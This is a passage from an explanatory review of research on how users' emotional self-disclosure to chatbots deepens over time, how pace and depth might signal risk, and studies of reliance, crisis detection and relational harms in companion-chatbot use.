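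A supportive listener may not be enough to stop someone from brooding. *The daily relations of co-rumination and perseverative cognition* describes research on verbal rumination, in which someone repeatedly brings up a problem but the listener does not encourage them to dwell on it. People who got good support were happier with the friendship, but anxiety and brooding were high afterwards whether the support was good or poor. If the same holds for chatbots, a user could rate every conversation as comforting and still brood afterwards.

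Co-rumination is not always harmful. *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* cites a study that identified two groups of young people who co-ruminated a lot and had plenty of support, one with more depressive symptoms and one with fewer. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports a protective effect in early adolescence, and cites evidence that co-rumination does not necessarily harm young adults with good relationships. Most of this research concerns children and adolescents, as *Investigating links between co-rumination and personality, social functioning, and emotional well-being* notes, so it may not apply to adults who talk to chatbots.

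### Short records and missing sessions

Two measurements can show that a score changed, but not the shape of its trajectory. In the four-week study by Hwang and colleagues, people who already used companion chatbots talked once a week to a generic chatbot built for the research. In the first week, they rated their attachment to it 0.30 points lower than their attachment to their own companion. The gap was 0.79 in the second week and 0.24 in the fourth. Researchers would have concluded that attachment was fading if they had measured only the first two weeks, and that it was growing if they had measured only the second and fourth.

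Rating errors are also a bigger problem for changes than for single scores, because a difference contains the errors of both ratings. ChatGPT's average error in peak ratings on the Experiencing Scale was larger than the pupils' average rise of 0.60 points between sessions 1 and 6. If a model with errors that large rated one pupil's two sessions, a 0.60-point rise could easily be due to error alone.

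Regression to the mean can make a change in scores look like the effect of an intervention. People who score very high on one occasion tend to score closer to the average next time, partly because they were first measured at a bad moment. In the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, people who started out very lonely or emotionally dependent tended to have less extreme scores four weeks later, and the researchers give regression to the mean as a possible reason. The coefficient for initial dependence was 0.76, so someone who began 2 points above the average would be expected to finish about 1.5 points above it. A company that flagged users on their worst night would usually see their scores fall afterwards, whatever it did in response.

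Missing sessions create a different bias. The school counselling trial assigned 167 pupils to counselling, but Geyer and colleagues could analyse only 60. They excluded 35 who had attended fewer than seven sessions, 66 without usable recordings of both sessions, and 6 with incomplete questionnaires. The result therefore applies to pupils who stayed, and gives little information about those who gave up. Chatbot logs have similar gaps. A user who stops writing may have recovered, moved to another app or become too ill to type, and the last score before the gap would be the same in each case.

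The length of a study can also change its result, as it did for the heart-attack patients and the pupils. A company that measured a user's mood the morning after a deep conversation could miss a delayed benefit, and one that measured it after a month could mistake a temporary benefit for a lasting one.

### Studies of chatbot users

As of December 2026, no published study appears to score the depth of users' messages to a chatbot, follow the scores over time and test whether their trajectory predicts later well-being, though several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close.

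Hwang and colleagues measured disclosure depth repeatedly, but by questionnaire. Participants rated their disclosures to the new chatbot 0.96 points shallower than those to their own companions in the first week, and 0.54 points shallower by the fourth. One of the paper's tables labels this measure "diverged", although its figures show that the gap narrowed. The number of participants fell from 110 to 84 over the same period. The researchers tested how ratings changed and which ratings were associated, but not whether people whose disclosures deepened fastest were better or worse off later. Disclosure did not consistently predict attachment or dependence across the four weeks, whereas engagement with the chatbot did.

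Fang and colleagues had the data for a more direct test, because a language model scored each daily conversation for disclosure of information, thoughts and feelings. But the paper reports these scores as an average for each participant, which discards their order.

*Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (Laban, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) followed 34 people who cared for a relative or friend. Each had ten online conversations with the robot Pepper over five weeks. The carers spoke for longer as the weeks went on and felt they were disclosing more, while their loneliness fell by about 0.05 points per session. The researchers tested each trend against the session number, so their results don't show whether opening up made the carers less lonely, or whether those who opened up most were the ones whose loneliness fell most. The carers' stress was lowest at the fifth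 session and slightly higher at the tenth, although that difference was not significant.

The one-year study of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to linking change in disclosure with well-being. Their model includes disclosure at both surveys, so the coefficient for later disclosure is based on differences between people who gave similar answers at the start. The change score in the school study worked in a similar way. Users who had become more willing to confide than expected had slightly lower well-being, whereas pupils in the school study whose experiencing had risen more than expected were doing better. The setting or the measures could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues recommend three or more surveys, frequent short questionnaires or continuous logging of use.

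*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) examined people's motives for using AI rather than how much they disclosed to it. The researchers asked 114 adults about motives such as escape, company or getting things done, then surveyed them again a year later. Stronger motives of every kind predicted more problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often people used it, even among those who had wanted practical help. The researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they can't say when it began. Depth scores might not have revealed it either, because someone who uses a chatbot to escape a bad evening may never mention it.

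## What pacing adds, and how crises differ

Evidence is mixed on whether a user whose disclosures deepen in one evening warrants more concern than one who takes a year to open up. Which user opened up faster can also depend on how time is measured.

### Three clocks

Each measure of pace divides the rise in depth by a different quantity:

- Pace per turn: the rise divided by the number of messages the user sent while it happened.
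- Pace per day: the rise divided by the days it took.
- Pace relative to the relationship's age: the rise divided by the days since the user first talked to the chatbot.

Suppose a man has used a chatbot for 200 days, mostly for recipes. One evening he asks how long to roast a chicken, which scores 1 on a four-level depth scale. Over the next 40 minutes he sends 20 more messages, and the last one, about why his marriage is ending, scores 4. A woman new to the same chatbot sends it one message a day. Her first scores 1, and her seventh, six days later, scores 4.

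| Clock | Man | Woman | Who is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per message | 3 ÷ 20 = 0.15 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | Woman |
| Per day | 3 ÷ (1/36) = 108 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | Man |
| Per day since first use | 3 ÷ 200 = 0.015 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 | Woman |

The man's conversation is extremely fast by the second clock and extremely slow by the third. An alarm based on pace per day would flag him but not the woman, and an alarm based on either of the others would do the opposite.

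All three clocks have weaknesses. Pace per turn depends on how people divide what they say into messages. If the man had told the whole story in one long message after asking about the chicken, his pace would have been 3 levels per message, twenty times as fast. Pace per day gives impossible figures for short periods, such as a rise of 108 levels in a day on a four-level scale. A company could avoid this by comparing the highest score on each day, which would make the man's pace 3 levels per day.

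Switching apps resets the relationship's age, but the person may keep their old habits. When Hwang and colleagues introduced companion users to a new chatbot, people's views of their existing companions strongly predicted their views of the new one. Someone who confides in a new app on the first night may just be continuing a habit from the old one.

### Too much too soon

People usually expect intimacy to take time. Farber describes the Johari window, a diagram that sorts facts about a person by whether the person knows them and whether others do. The area for facts known to both the person and others is small when two people meet and grows as they share more. In a 1976 experiment by Camille Wortman and her colleagues, people liked a stranger less when he revealed something intimate early in a conversation than when he did so late.

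A listener's discomfort can protect the speaker, because an awkward silence gives him a reason to stop before he says something he will regret. A chatbot that responds warmly to everything removes this protection. But the 1976 experiment measured what listeners thought of the speaker, so it can't show that disclosing early harmed him.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) looked at the speaker's side in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They had 127 people in the United States talk to a chatbot for a few minutes on each of two days. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly companion that would remember them, and to the rest as a friendly stranger that would forget everything. It asked about loneliness and lost relationships on one day and about things like music and cooking on the other, in random order.

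When the emotional questions came on the first day, people felt less comfortable answering the companion than the stranger. On a scale from 1 to 7, average comfort was 5.20 with the companion and about 5.9 with the stranger (the paper reports both 5.96 and 5.92). When the emotional questions came on the second day, the averages were 5.87 and 6.04, and the difference was not significant. Several people who talked to the companion said that starting with easy topics had helped them open up, or would have.

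This is some evidence that a chatbot posing as a friend can ask for too much too soon. But the chatbot asked every question from a script, so the experiment tested how fast a chatbot should ask, not how fast a user chooses to confide. It also measured only comfort, so it can't show whether anyone was better off.

A slow start also has risks. Among people who began with the easy questions, those who talked to the companion were more eager to continue than those who talked to the stranger, by about one point on the seven-point scale on both days. People may also want to keep using a chatbot that puts them at ease before asking about their loneliness, so a slow start does not protect them from becoming dependent on it.

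Trauma treatment offers another argument for going slowly. In the psychiatrist Judith Herman's influential 1992 model, patients establish safety before they recount what happened. A person who describes an assault to a chatbot late at night may have no such preparation, and nobody is there to notice if she becomes overwhelmed. Clinicians disagree about how much preparation patients need, however. In 2016 Ad de Jongh and colleagues argued that research had not shown a separate stabilising phase to be necessary, even for people with complex trauma. Patients who skip this phase still have a therapist with them, so a lack of support may matter more than speed when someone discloses trauma to a chatbot.

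### Closeness in forty-five minutes

In 1997, the psychologist Arthur Aron and his colleagues showed that strangers can become close within one session. They gave pairs of students 45 minutes and 36 questions in three sets, with each set more personal than the last. Both partners answered every question. Afterwards these pairs felt closer to each other than pairs who had spent the time on small talk.

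The procedure deepens disclosure very quickly when measured in days but gradually from turn to turn, much like the man's conversation about his marriage, so deepening can be quick without being abrupt. Aron and his colleagues doubted that it produced loyalty, dependence or commitment, which may take longer to develop. If they were right, a single intense evening with a chatbot is unlikely to make someone dependent on it, though it might be the first of many. The comparison is imperfect because both students took a risk by answering, whereas only the user does when talking to a chatbot.

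People also confide in strangers because they don't expect to see them again. Cox and colleagues describe this "stranger on the train" effect and a similar one online, where anonymity makes people more willing to share bad experiences. If a passenger tells the person beside her about an affair before the train reaches the next station, the pace of disclosure relative to the relationship's age would be about as high as it could be, even though she is confiding because no relationship will follow.

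A chatbot can offer some of the same freedom. In the two-day experiment, people who talked to the "stranger" said they felt anonymous and less judged, and some found the emotional questions more comfortable than the ones about hobbies. The researchers logged everything typed to both chatbots, so the effect depended on what people believed. A user may confide quickly because he mistakenly thinks a conversation is temporary. That is a good reason to worry about his privacy, but we can infer little about his state of mind from how quickly he confided.

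### No standard timetable

A speed limit is harder to set because disclosure doesn't seem to deepen at a similar rate for everyone. In one 12-week study, 28 people in relationships with chatbots answered questionnaires every two weeks. Their conversations deepened in at least four different ways, and the range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured. Some people found even play, fantasy and talk about their day intimate, so a scale might record no deepening when the user felt a great deal. Another 12-week study interviewed 25 Replika users. Their relationships mostly formed gradually, as social penetration theory predicts, but they differed widely in when they began to confide.

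The same person can also open up quickly at first and slowly later. Farber quotes a man who shares 80 per cent of himself with almost anyone but makes people "fight every inch" for the rest. That man's depth scores would rise sharply on the first day and then barely change for months. The early rise would be normal for him, but a small rise later might matter a lot.

Public events also change the pace of disclosure. Farber observes that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans shared their beliefs in far greater depth and with far more people. Something similar happened after Hurricane Katrina. A chatbot company that measured pace in the week of a disaster would see thousands of users disclose faster for the same understandable reason.

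A measure of disclosure speed would miss the sequence of feelings that therapy clients describe. In interviews that Farber, Barbara Berano and Joseph Capobianco published in 2004, clients said that disclosing something difficult first brought shame and anxiety, then safety and pride. Disclosing to the therapist also made it easier to disclose again, both in therapy and to family and friends. Someone might therefore take months to say the first hard thing and only days to say the next. Her pace would be rising because therapy was going well, and the best sign of this would be a conversation with her sister, which the session logs would not record.

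### Sudden switches and gradual escalation

Depth can increase without any change in mood. Research on "moments of change" tracks mood directly. *Identifying Moments of Change from Longitudinal User Text* (Tsakalidis, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) defines a switch as a sudden shift from positive to negative mood, or the reverse, and an escalation as a gradual progression towards more positive or more negative mood. Either can be an improvement. In one example of a switch, a user complains about another useless day and then announces that they have got a job.

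The researchers took 500 timelines from TalkLife, a peer-support network for mental health. Each timeline covered about two weeks around a change in how often the person posted. Three annotators read the 18,702 posts and marked switches and escalations. All three agreed on only 8 per cent of the posts that any of them had marked as part of a switch, and on 19 per cent of those marked as part of an escalation. The researchers accepted a label when at least two annotators agreed, which left 885 posts in switches and 2,018 in escalations.

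*Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent competition in which research teams tried to detect both kinds of change in social media timelines. A switch occurred when a well-being score changed by more than 2 points between consecutive posts, according to *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026* (Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina, 2026). The score was based on the Global Assessment of Functioning, a clinical rating of how well someone is coping.

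Under this rule, a drop from 5 to 2 counts as a switch, but a decline from 8 to 6 to 4 to 2 does not, although it is twice as large. The escalation label is meant to catch declines like the second. The rule also does not account for the time between posts, so a "sudden" change may have happened over ten minutes or three weeks.

Annotators need to avoid confusing strong language with a worsening mood. *LiFT* (2026), which tests language models on the same kind of timeline, tells annotators not to count a new topic by itself as a change in mood, or stronger wording as an escalation unless the severity has increased. By these rules, the man who went from asking about a chicken to talking about his marriage might show no moment of change, because he may already have been miserable when he asked about the chicken.

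### How well programs detect these changes

Researchers usually score detection with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model that Tsakalidis and colleagues built scored .316 for switches and .508 for escalations, where a perfect score is 1. It found 26 per cent of the posts in switches (recall), and 40 per cent of its switch flags were correct (precision). The best model that read each post alone scored .287 for switches and .436 for escalations. Reading the posts in order therefore helped, especially with escalations.

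The model had trouble learning what was normal for each person. Most people on TalkLife write about their problems, so the model treated low mood as the usual state. It flagged cheerful posts as switches and missed many of the declines in mood that a monitoring system would need to find. A monitor for companion chatbots could make the same mistake with anyone who mostly logs on when sad.

Escalations were also easier to find in 2026. The system in *CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) came fourth in this part of the competition, with an average F1 of .572, the same as the organisers' strongest baseline. Its score for escalations rose from .585 to .714 after the team gave the model later posts and adjusted how many posts it processed at once. Using later posts would help a researcher studying old conversations, but a live system can't use messages that a user hasn't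 sent yet.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Team MKC at CLPsych 2026*, scored .55 with a model that read only two posts at a time. They say that reading more posts at once could in principle capture escalation better, but with about 500 training samples, models that read more tended to learn quirks of the data. The final test covered only ten people, so small differences between teams mean little. These three teams ran their models locally to protect users' privacy, so they could not use the strongest commercial models. A company with its own frontier model and far more data could probably do better, although it would still need people to agree on what counts as a change.

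### Suicidal intent at any pace

Someone who says they intend to kill themselves needs a response, however quickly or slowly they came to say it. Pace can't be calculated for a first message, because it requires two scores. Pace also misses a crisis when the scores are already at the maximum. A woman who has written at level 4 every night for a month and now says she has chosen a date still has a pace of 0. A blunt statement such as "I'm going to do it tonight" might even lower her score, because it describes no feelings.

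Programs that look for changes in mood can miss these statements too. Tsakalidis and colleagues' best model missed a post from a person asking someone to text them because they were about to harm themselves. The researchers suggest adding a separate check for self-harm that assesses each post by itself. This check would not depend on whether the person's mood had been falling for weeks or had dropped that afternoon.

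A gradual decline with a believable explanation can look harmless from outside. According to NPR, Sophie Rottenberg's parents noticed in the autumn of 2024 that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and they attributed this to her job search. She first used the word "depression" around Thanksgiving. During that time, she confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT.

Less explicit cases are harder. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and users in a mental health crisis. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes handle role-play and creative writing about suicide poorly. A story can approach the subject over many turns, and the earlier messages may help show whether the writer is talking about herself. Waiting for a trend across messages makes sense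 only while the writer's meaning is unclear.

In a crisis, the speed of the response matters more than the speed of disclosure. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that a system meant to warn families had not done so. A better measure of how fast users open up would not solve either problem.

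OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company reported about 800 million weekly users that month, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that about 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

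These estimates are more than a year old and cover a general assistant. OpenAI also warned that small differences in method could change them a lot because the conversations are so rare. The 18 per cent of highly disclosing Character.AI chats that involved suicidal thoughts can't be compared with them directly, because that figure counts conversations instead of people and may include fiction. But it suggests that crises are much more common among deep disclosures than among ordinary messages, whether or not the disclosures came quickly.

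### Pace as an addition to depth

Pace is most useful when each user is compared with their own history. A depth score treats a personal disclosure from a man who had only ever asked for recipes the same as one from someone who has always confided freely. Comparing each with their own history would mark the first man's disclosure as unusual. Something may have happened to him that day, and the chatbot could reasonably ask what happened or whether anyone is with him. But the comparison needs a long history, so it can't help with new users, and an unusual disclosure could equally mean that he finally felt able to talk.

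A low pace is much less informative. A user who confides slightly more each week while seeing slightly less of his friends will never trigger an alarm based on speed. The grieving woman could easily be the faster of the two people who might have sent the message about their mother's death. She might write it on her first evening with the chatbot and tell her brother a few days later. The man who has stopped returning his friends' calls might take a year to write the same words, so a system that treated speed as danger would flag her but not him.

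## What the user's life and reliance add

The two people who might have sent the message about their mother's death differ mainly in what they do away from the chatbot. To tell them apart, a rater would need to know whether the user has other people to confide in, why they came to the chatbot, whether they can stop using it, and whether they rely on it instead of their own judgement.

### Other people to confide in

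*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the support they got from AI and sorted them by their answers into five groups. The largest group, 378 people, scored highest on emotional support and companionship from AI. It also had the lowest average well-being and reported the least support from other people (1.76, compared with 3.58 in the group that got the least support from AI).

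The researchers present these averages as descriptive and did not test the relationships. Oddly, the group with the least human support reported the least need for it, so some of the pattern may come from how people answered the questionnaire.

People can rely heavily on an AI without being isolated. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They found moderate or severe signs of reliance in 3,850 of them. In most of these, the user seemed to have some human support, but with gaps that Claude filled. In about a quarter, the user's support had collapsed or the user had rejected it. A smaller share of users had strong support.

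A user may also have friends but not confide in them. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts while at first keeping them from the people close to her. When a user makes a deep disclosure, asking whether they have told anyone else about it is more useful than asking whether they have friends.

### Why people came

Among Character.AI users, disclosure was associated with lower well-being only for people who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Knowing a user's purpose therefore helps in interpreting disclosure, but that purpose can change. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that people often come to AI for a task and end up with emotional support. For example, someone who asks for help apologizing to a partner may mention feeling guilty, get a kind reply, and say more next time.

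They support this with another result from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather talk to a person or an AI about personal issues. Among those given personal topics, preference for a person fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Among those who could talk about anything, preference for a person fell by 5.4 per cent and preference for AI rose by 9.5 per cent. Preferences hardly changed among those given impersonal topics.

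So people's preferences may shift even when a trial finds that the topic has no effect on loneliness or dependence. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do. For example, someone could become more willing to talk to an AI and still call her sister every Sunday.

### Stopping and deferring

Someone who uses a chatbot heavily may still be able to stop. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit forums about AI dangers and chatbot addiction. Of the 1,185 posts in their table of themes, 153 were about relapse, recovery and support. One user had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with a single chatbot. Another had given up a chatbot after deciding it was worsening an existing mental health problem.

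These accounts show what losing control can feel like, but not how common it is, because people who use chatbots without trouble have little reason to post on an addiction forum. Questionnaires address the problem more directly, with items such as "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" (quoted in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 2026).

Deference means giving the chatbot authority over decisions or judgements. Sharma and colleagues note that this isn't always a problem, since children defer to parents and patients defer to doctors. They are concerned about deference that leaves people with false beliefs, moral judgements that aren't really theirs, or actions that go against their own values. On their four-level scale, telling the AI "you're the expert on this" is mild, while submitting completely to its wisdom is severe.

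Users who disclose deeply may or may not defer to the chatbot. A man might describe the end of his marriage in great detail and then decide for himself whether to write to his wife. Another might say little about his marriage but send his wife whatever message the chatbot drafts.

### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

The most detailed attempt to find such signs in companion chats is the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which Nguyen, Li and colleagues set out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026). They define emotional reliance as how much people turn to an AI for emotional support and help managing their feelings. It becomes overreliance when it is increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

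Overreliance is harder to identify when an AI gives comfort than when it gives factual advice. A user who accepts a wrong answer has relied on the AI too much. Comfort can't be checked against a correct answer, and a limit based on amount alone would require someone to decide how much is too much.

The taxonomy lists 14 reliance behaviours, which describe how someone uses the AI, separately from 35 harms, which describe what happens as a result. Nguyen and colleagues drew the behaviours from 44 papers and the harms from 69. Keeping the two apart lets researchers test whether a behaviour accompanies harm instead of assuming it does.

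They applied the taxonomy to chats that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to Hwang and colleagues for an earlier study. After removing 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 adults. Three to five coders read each conversation and marked every behaviour and harm in each message. The coders then reviewed one another's labels and kept those with majority support.

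At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2 per cent), and at least one harm in 12 (10.5 per cent). The table lists all 14 behaviours. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows for different numbers of coders. The last column gives the best F1 score of any automatic detector.

| Reliance behaviour | Times coded | Conversations | Agreement | Best F1 |
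|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one's private life | 608 | 35 | .71 | .85 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | .73 | .70 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 201 | 22 | .80 | .91 |
| Depending on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | .79 | .78 |
| Deferring to it on emotional matters | 87 | 13 | .80 | .93 |
| Distress when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 | .74 | .77 |
| Having one's mood changed by it | 32 | 9 | .76 | .91 |
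| Distress about separation or loss | 27 | 2 | .69 | .96 |
| Making it part of one's identity | 26 | 3 | .76 | .91 |
| Distress after conflict with it | 24 | 6 | .58 | .78 |
| Claiming that it is unique or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | .71 | .96 |
| Feeling less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | .82 | 1.00 |
| Feeling less need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | .66 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1 | .53 | 0 |

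About 10 per cent of users' messages contained one of the behaviours, and 61 per cent of those messages came from just five conversations.

The harms affect individuals, their close relationships and their wider social lives. Coders counted a harm only if the transcript connected it to the AI. Grief over a mother's death would not count, but distress at the chatbot's response to that grief could.

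| Level | Harms observed, with times coded | Harms never observed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Negative emotions (37), anger (14), distress (9), sadness (7), undermined confidence (3), helplessness (2), harm to self-concept (2), loneliness (2), loss of autonomy (2), undermined self-trust (2), mental adversity (1), lower well-being (1), boundary violation (1) | Privacy violation, resignation, depression, feeling unworthy of attention, poorer emotional adjustment, impaired memory, physical adversity |
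| Close relationships | Dependency (19), attachment (5), lower satisfaction (3), stress from conflict (2), loss of trust (1), withdrawal or exclusion (1), lower relationship quality (1), redirected feelings (1) | Feeling less authentic, lower commitment |
| Wider social life | Divorce (1) | Social exclusion, isolation, damage to social networks, social adversity |

Many of these harms were brief or mild. In one of the 12 conversations, someone fell out with a chatbot over its sense of humour and turned down its offer of friendship. Another was about a fictional break-up, even though the researchers had tried to exclude role-play.

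### Disclosure as a reliance label

Sharing one's private life was the most frequently coded behaviour, at 35.5 per cent of the total. The label covers personally meaningful information, such as emotions, health, relationships, money or loneliness. The message about the mother would get this label whether the woman or the man had sent it, so the reliance labels have the same ambiguity as depth scores.

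The figure of 63.2 per cent is the share of conversations with at least one behaviour that may be relevant to overreliance, not the share of users who rely on a chatbot too much. The most widespread behaviour, treating the AI as a genuine companion, is also ambiguous. One user received that label for asking a chatbot about its life as a spy and offering to listen.

Nguyen and colleagues say that disclosure, trust and companionship aren't inherently harmful, and that a behaviour's meaning depends on what accompanies it. They advise against combining the behaviours into a single overreliance score. That score would mostly reflect how much people confided and how warmly they treated the chatbot, because those two labels account for 62 per cent of everything the coders marked.

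### How well coders and detectors did

Coders agreed fairly well. The median alpha was .73 for reliance behaviours and .78 for harms, and only two of the 36 codes with an estimate, distress after conflict and compulsive return, fell below .60. The researchers could not calculate agreement for the 13 harms that never appeared.

To see whether AI could do the coding, Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each behaviour with three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7. Each model judged one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. They called a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least .70 for the behaviour and at least .80 when averaged with its F1 for messages without the behaviour. Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a satisfactory detector.

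The scores are probably optimistic. The researchers tried up to 24 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each behaviour, and the best of that many results will tend to benefit from luck. For instance, GLM detected "feeling less alone" perfectly in some set-ups, while Kimi missed every example in every set-up.

The test sets also used an artificial ratio of one positive example to four negatives. In the actual chats, deference occurred in about one user message in 146, and a claim that the AI was unique in about one in 800. A larger share of a detector's flags would therefore be wrong in real use. The researchers chose the ratio to compare common and rare behaviours fairly, and they warn against treating the results as estimates of precision in ordinary conversations.

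No detector found any examples of the two rarest behaviours, feeling less need to talk to others and returning compulsively. There were only five examples of one and one of the other, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models could learn to spot them. But these are the behaviours closest to losing human contact and being unable to stop, which are two of the facts that would be most useful for interpreting a deep disclosure.

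### Exclusivity, deference and distress at separation

If disclosure is an ambiguous signal, other reliance behaviours might be better ones. Nguyen and colleagues counted how often each of the five most common behaviours occurred together with a harm. People shared their private lives seven times as often as they deferred, but sharing occurred with a harm 26 times and deference 20 times. Deference was therefore accompanied by harm more often relative to how common it was.

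The next table adjusts for this. Its last column leaves out the harm called dependency, because its definition overlaps with the reliance behaviours.

| Behaviour | Pairings with harm | Pairings per 100 times coded | Per 100, without dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring on emotional matters | 20 | 23 | 16 |
| Depending for emotional support | 25 | 14 | 8 |
| Trusting its personal advice | 21 | 10 | 5 |
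| Treating it as a genuine companion | 27 | 6 | 5 |
| Sharing one's private life | 26 | 4 | 3 |

Per instance, deference was paired with harm about five times as often as disclosure was. This fits the idea that handing one's judgement over to a chatbot is a more specific sign of trouble than confiding in it. One user, for example, told a chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she followed its advice and her relationship ended badly.

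The comparison is fragile, however, because all the harm came from 12 conversations, so a single talkative user could change the order. The pairings aren't independent, since Nguyen and colleagues use the same remarks to illustrate more than one behaviour. Their figures for emotional dependence add up to 26, not the stated total of 25. The counts also can't show whether the behaviour or the harm came first.

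Sharma and colleagues found some support in a much larger set of conversations. They looked for signs that users had been misled or had acted against their own values, such as regret after sending a message that Claude had written. Among conversations with at least a moderate risk of this, such signs were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. But the same model rated both users' attitudes toward Claude and the apparent consequences from the same text, so part of the association may be an artifact of the ratings.

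A claim of exclusivity, such as "you understand me better than my husband does," should in theory be a strong signal, because it shows a rater where the chatbot stands among the user's other relationships. Disclosure alone, even of a painful secret, does not show that. But there were only 16 exclusivity claims in five conversations, and the researchers published no harm counts for them. Such a claim can also be accurate. A woman who looks after a sick husband and rarely leaves the house might be right that the chatbot is the only one she can talk to at three in the morning.

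Distress at separation suggests that a relationship matters to the user, but people also grieve when they lose relationships that were good for them. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) links the possible effects of such disruptions to the bonds users had formed, which can involve friendship and support as well as dependence.

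The taxonomy has little evidence on this signal, since all 27 examples came from two conversations. It also appears to use the same remark, a woman's comment that her chatbot no longer seemed to care whether she came back, as an example of both separation distress and harm. Any study that counts distress as both the signal and the outcome will find the two correlated.

### What transcripts leave out

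The coders never recorded isolation as a harm, but some of the 110 users may still have become isolated. People seldom mention in a chat that they have cancelled dinner or stopped answering the phone. The man in the example could write every night for a year without mentioning his friends. Zhang and colleagues had to ask people how much time they spent with others in person to find that heavier disclosers spent less.

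A missing fact can also make a user seem more isolated than she is. If the woman never tells the chatbot about the conversation with her brother, her transcript could look as solitary as the man's. Some of the users Sharma and colleagues describe as mentioning no support may have had support but no reason to mention it.

Short records make this worse. Among the 63 donors whose exports had usable dates, half had chat histories covering about two and a half hours or less, which is too short for a coder to recognise that someone is returning compulsively. Hwang and colleagues report that 139 donors had records spanning more than a month, so the dated exports may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues had a similar limitation by design, because they analysed each conversation separately to protect users' privacy. If a man consulted Claude about his girlfriend in 30 separate chats, each might look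 like an ordinary request for advice.

### Asking users, and what it costs

A short questionnaire could collect some of the missing facts, such as how often someone sees friends, whether they have told anyone else about a problem, and whether they have tried to use the chatbot less. Hwang and colleagues asked users of companion chatbots whether they felt an urge to use the chatbot more and more, and whether they would become restless if they had to stop.

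People may not answer such questions accurately, since compulsive users might understate their use and people who feel guilty about ordinary use might exaggerate it. Researchers could learn more by comparing people's answers with their chats. If users who call a chatbot irreplaceable also report seeing less of their friends, and those who only confide in it do not, calling it irreplaceable is a better warning sign than confiding in it.

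The data for a first test of this kind may already exist, since the people who donated the taxonomy's chats also answered questions about attachment, withdrawal and how deeply they disclosed. Nguyen and colleagues don't report comparing those answers with their codes. That comparison could show whether a code matches what users say about themselves, but repeated surveys would be needed to show whether the behaviour predicts later harm.

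Linking surveys to chats requires participants to give up a lot of privacy. Hwang and colleagues paid $5 for the survey and another $15 for chat histories, but only 167 of their 303 participants shared any. Their ethics board had recommended accepting a screenshot of the chatbot's avatar as proof of use, so that nobody had to share private conversations. The people who refuse may well be those whose chats are most sensitive or would harm them most if exposed, which would bias the results.

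Donors also share sensitive facts about people who never agreed to take part, such as a boyfriend's affair or a mother's drinking. Nguyen and colleagues kept the chats on their own systems and paraphrased quotations to make people harder to identify.

A company that gathered the same information about its customers would create a larger risk. A record of who is lonely, who can't stop using the product and who defers most readily could help the company protect them, but it would be just as useful for keeping them online. Nguyen and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, telling users what the company does with it and giving them some control. The method in *Who's in Charge?* avoids much of the risk by reporting summaries of many conversations instead of individual profiles. But a company could learn from these summaries that many of its heavy users lack support without learning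 whether the person typing is one of them.

### When attachment is valuable

Nguyen and colleagues accept that attachment to an AI, and even intimacy, can be meaningful without damaging a person's well-being or independence. They also recognise that a label such as overreliance carries assumptions about how people ought to find comfort, which may be unfair to people with few alternatives. In a discussion quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a user makes a similar point, objecting that people with anxiety or social phobia "may not have the support networks people assume".

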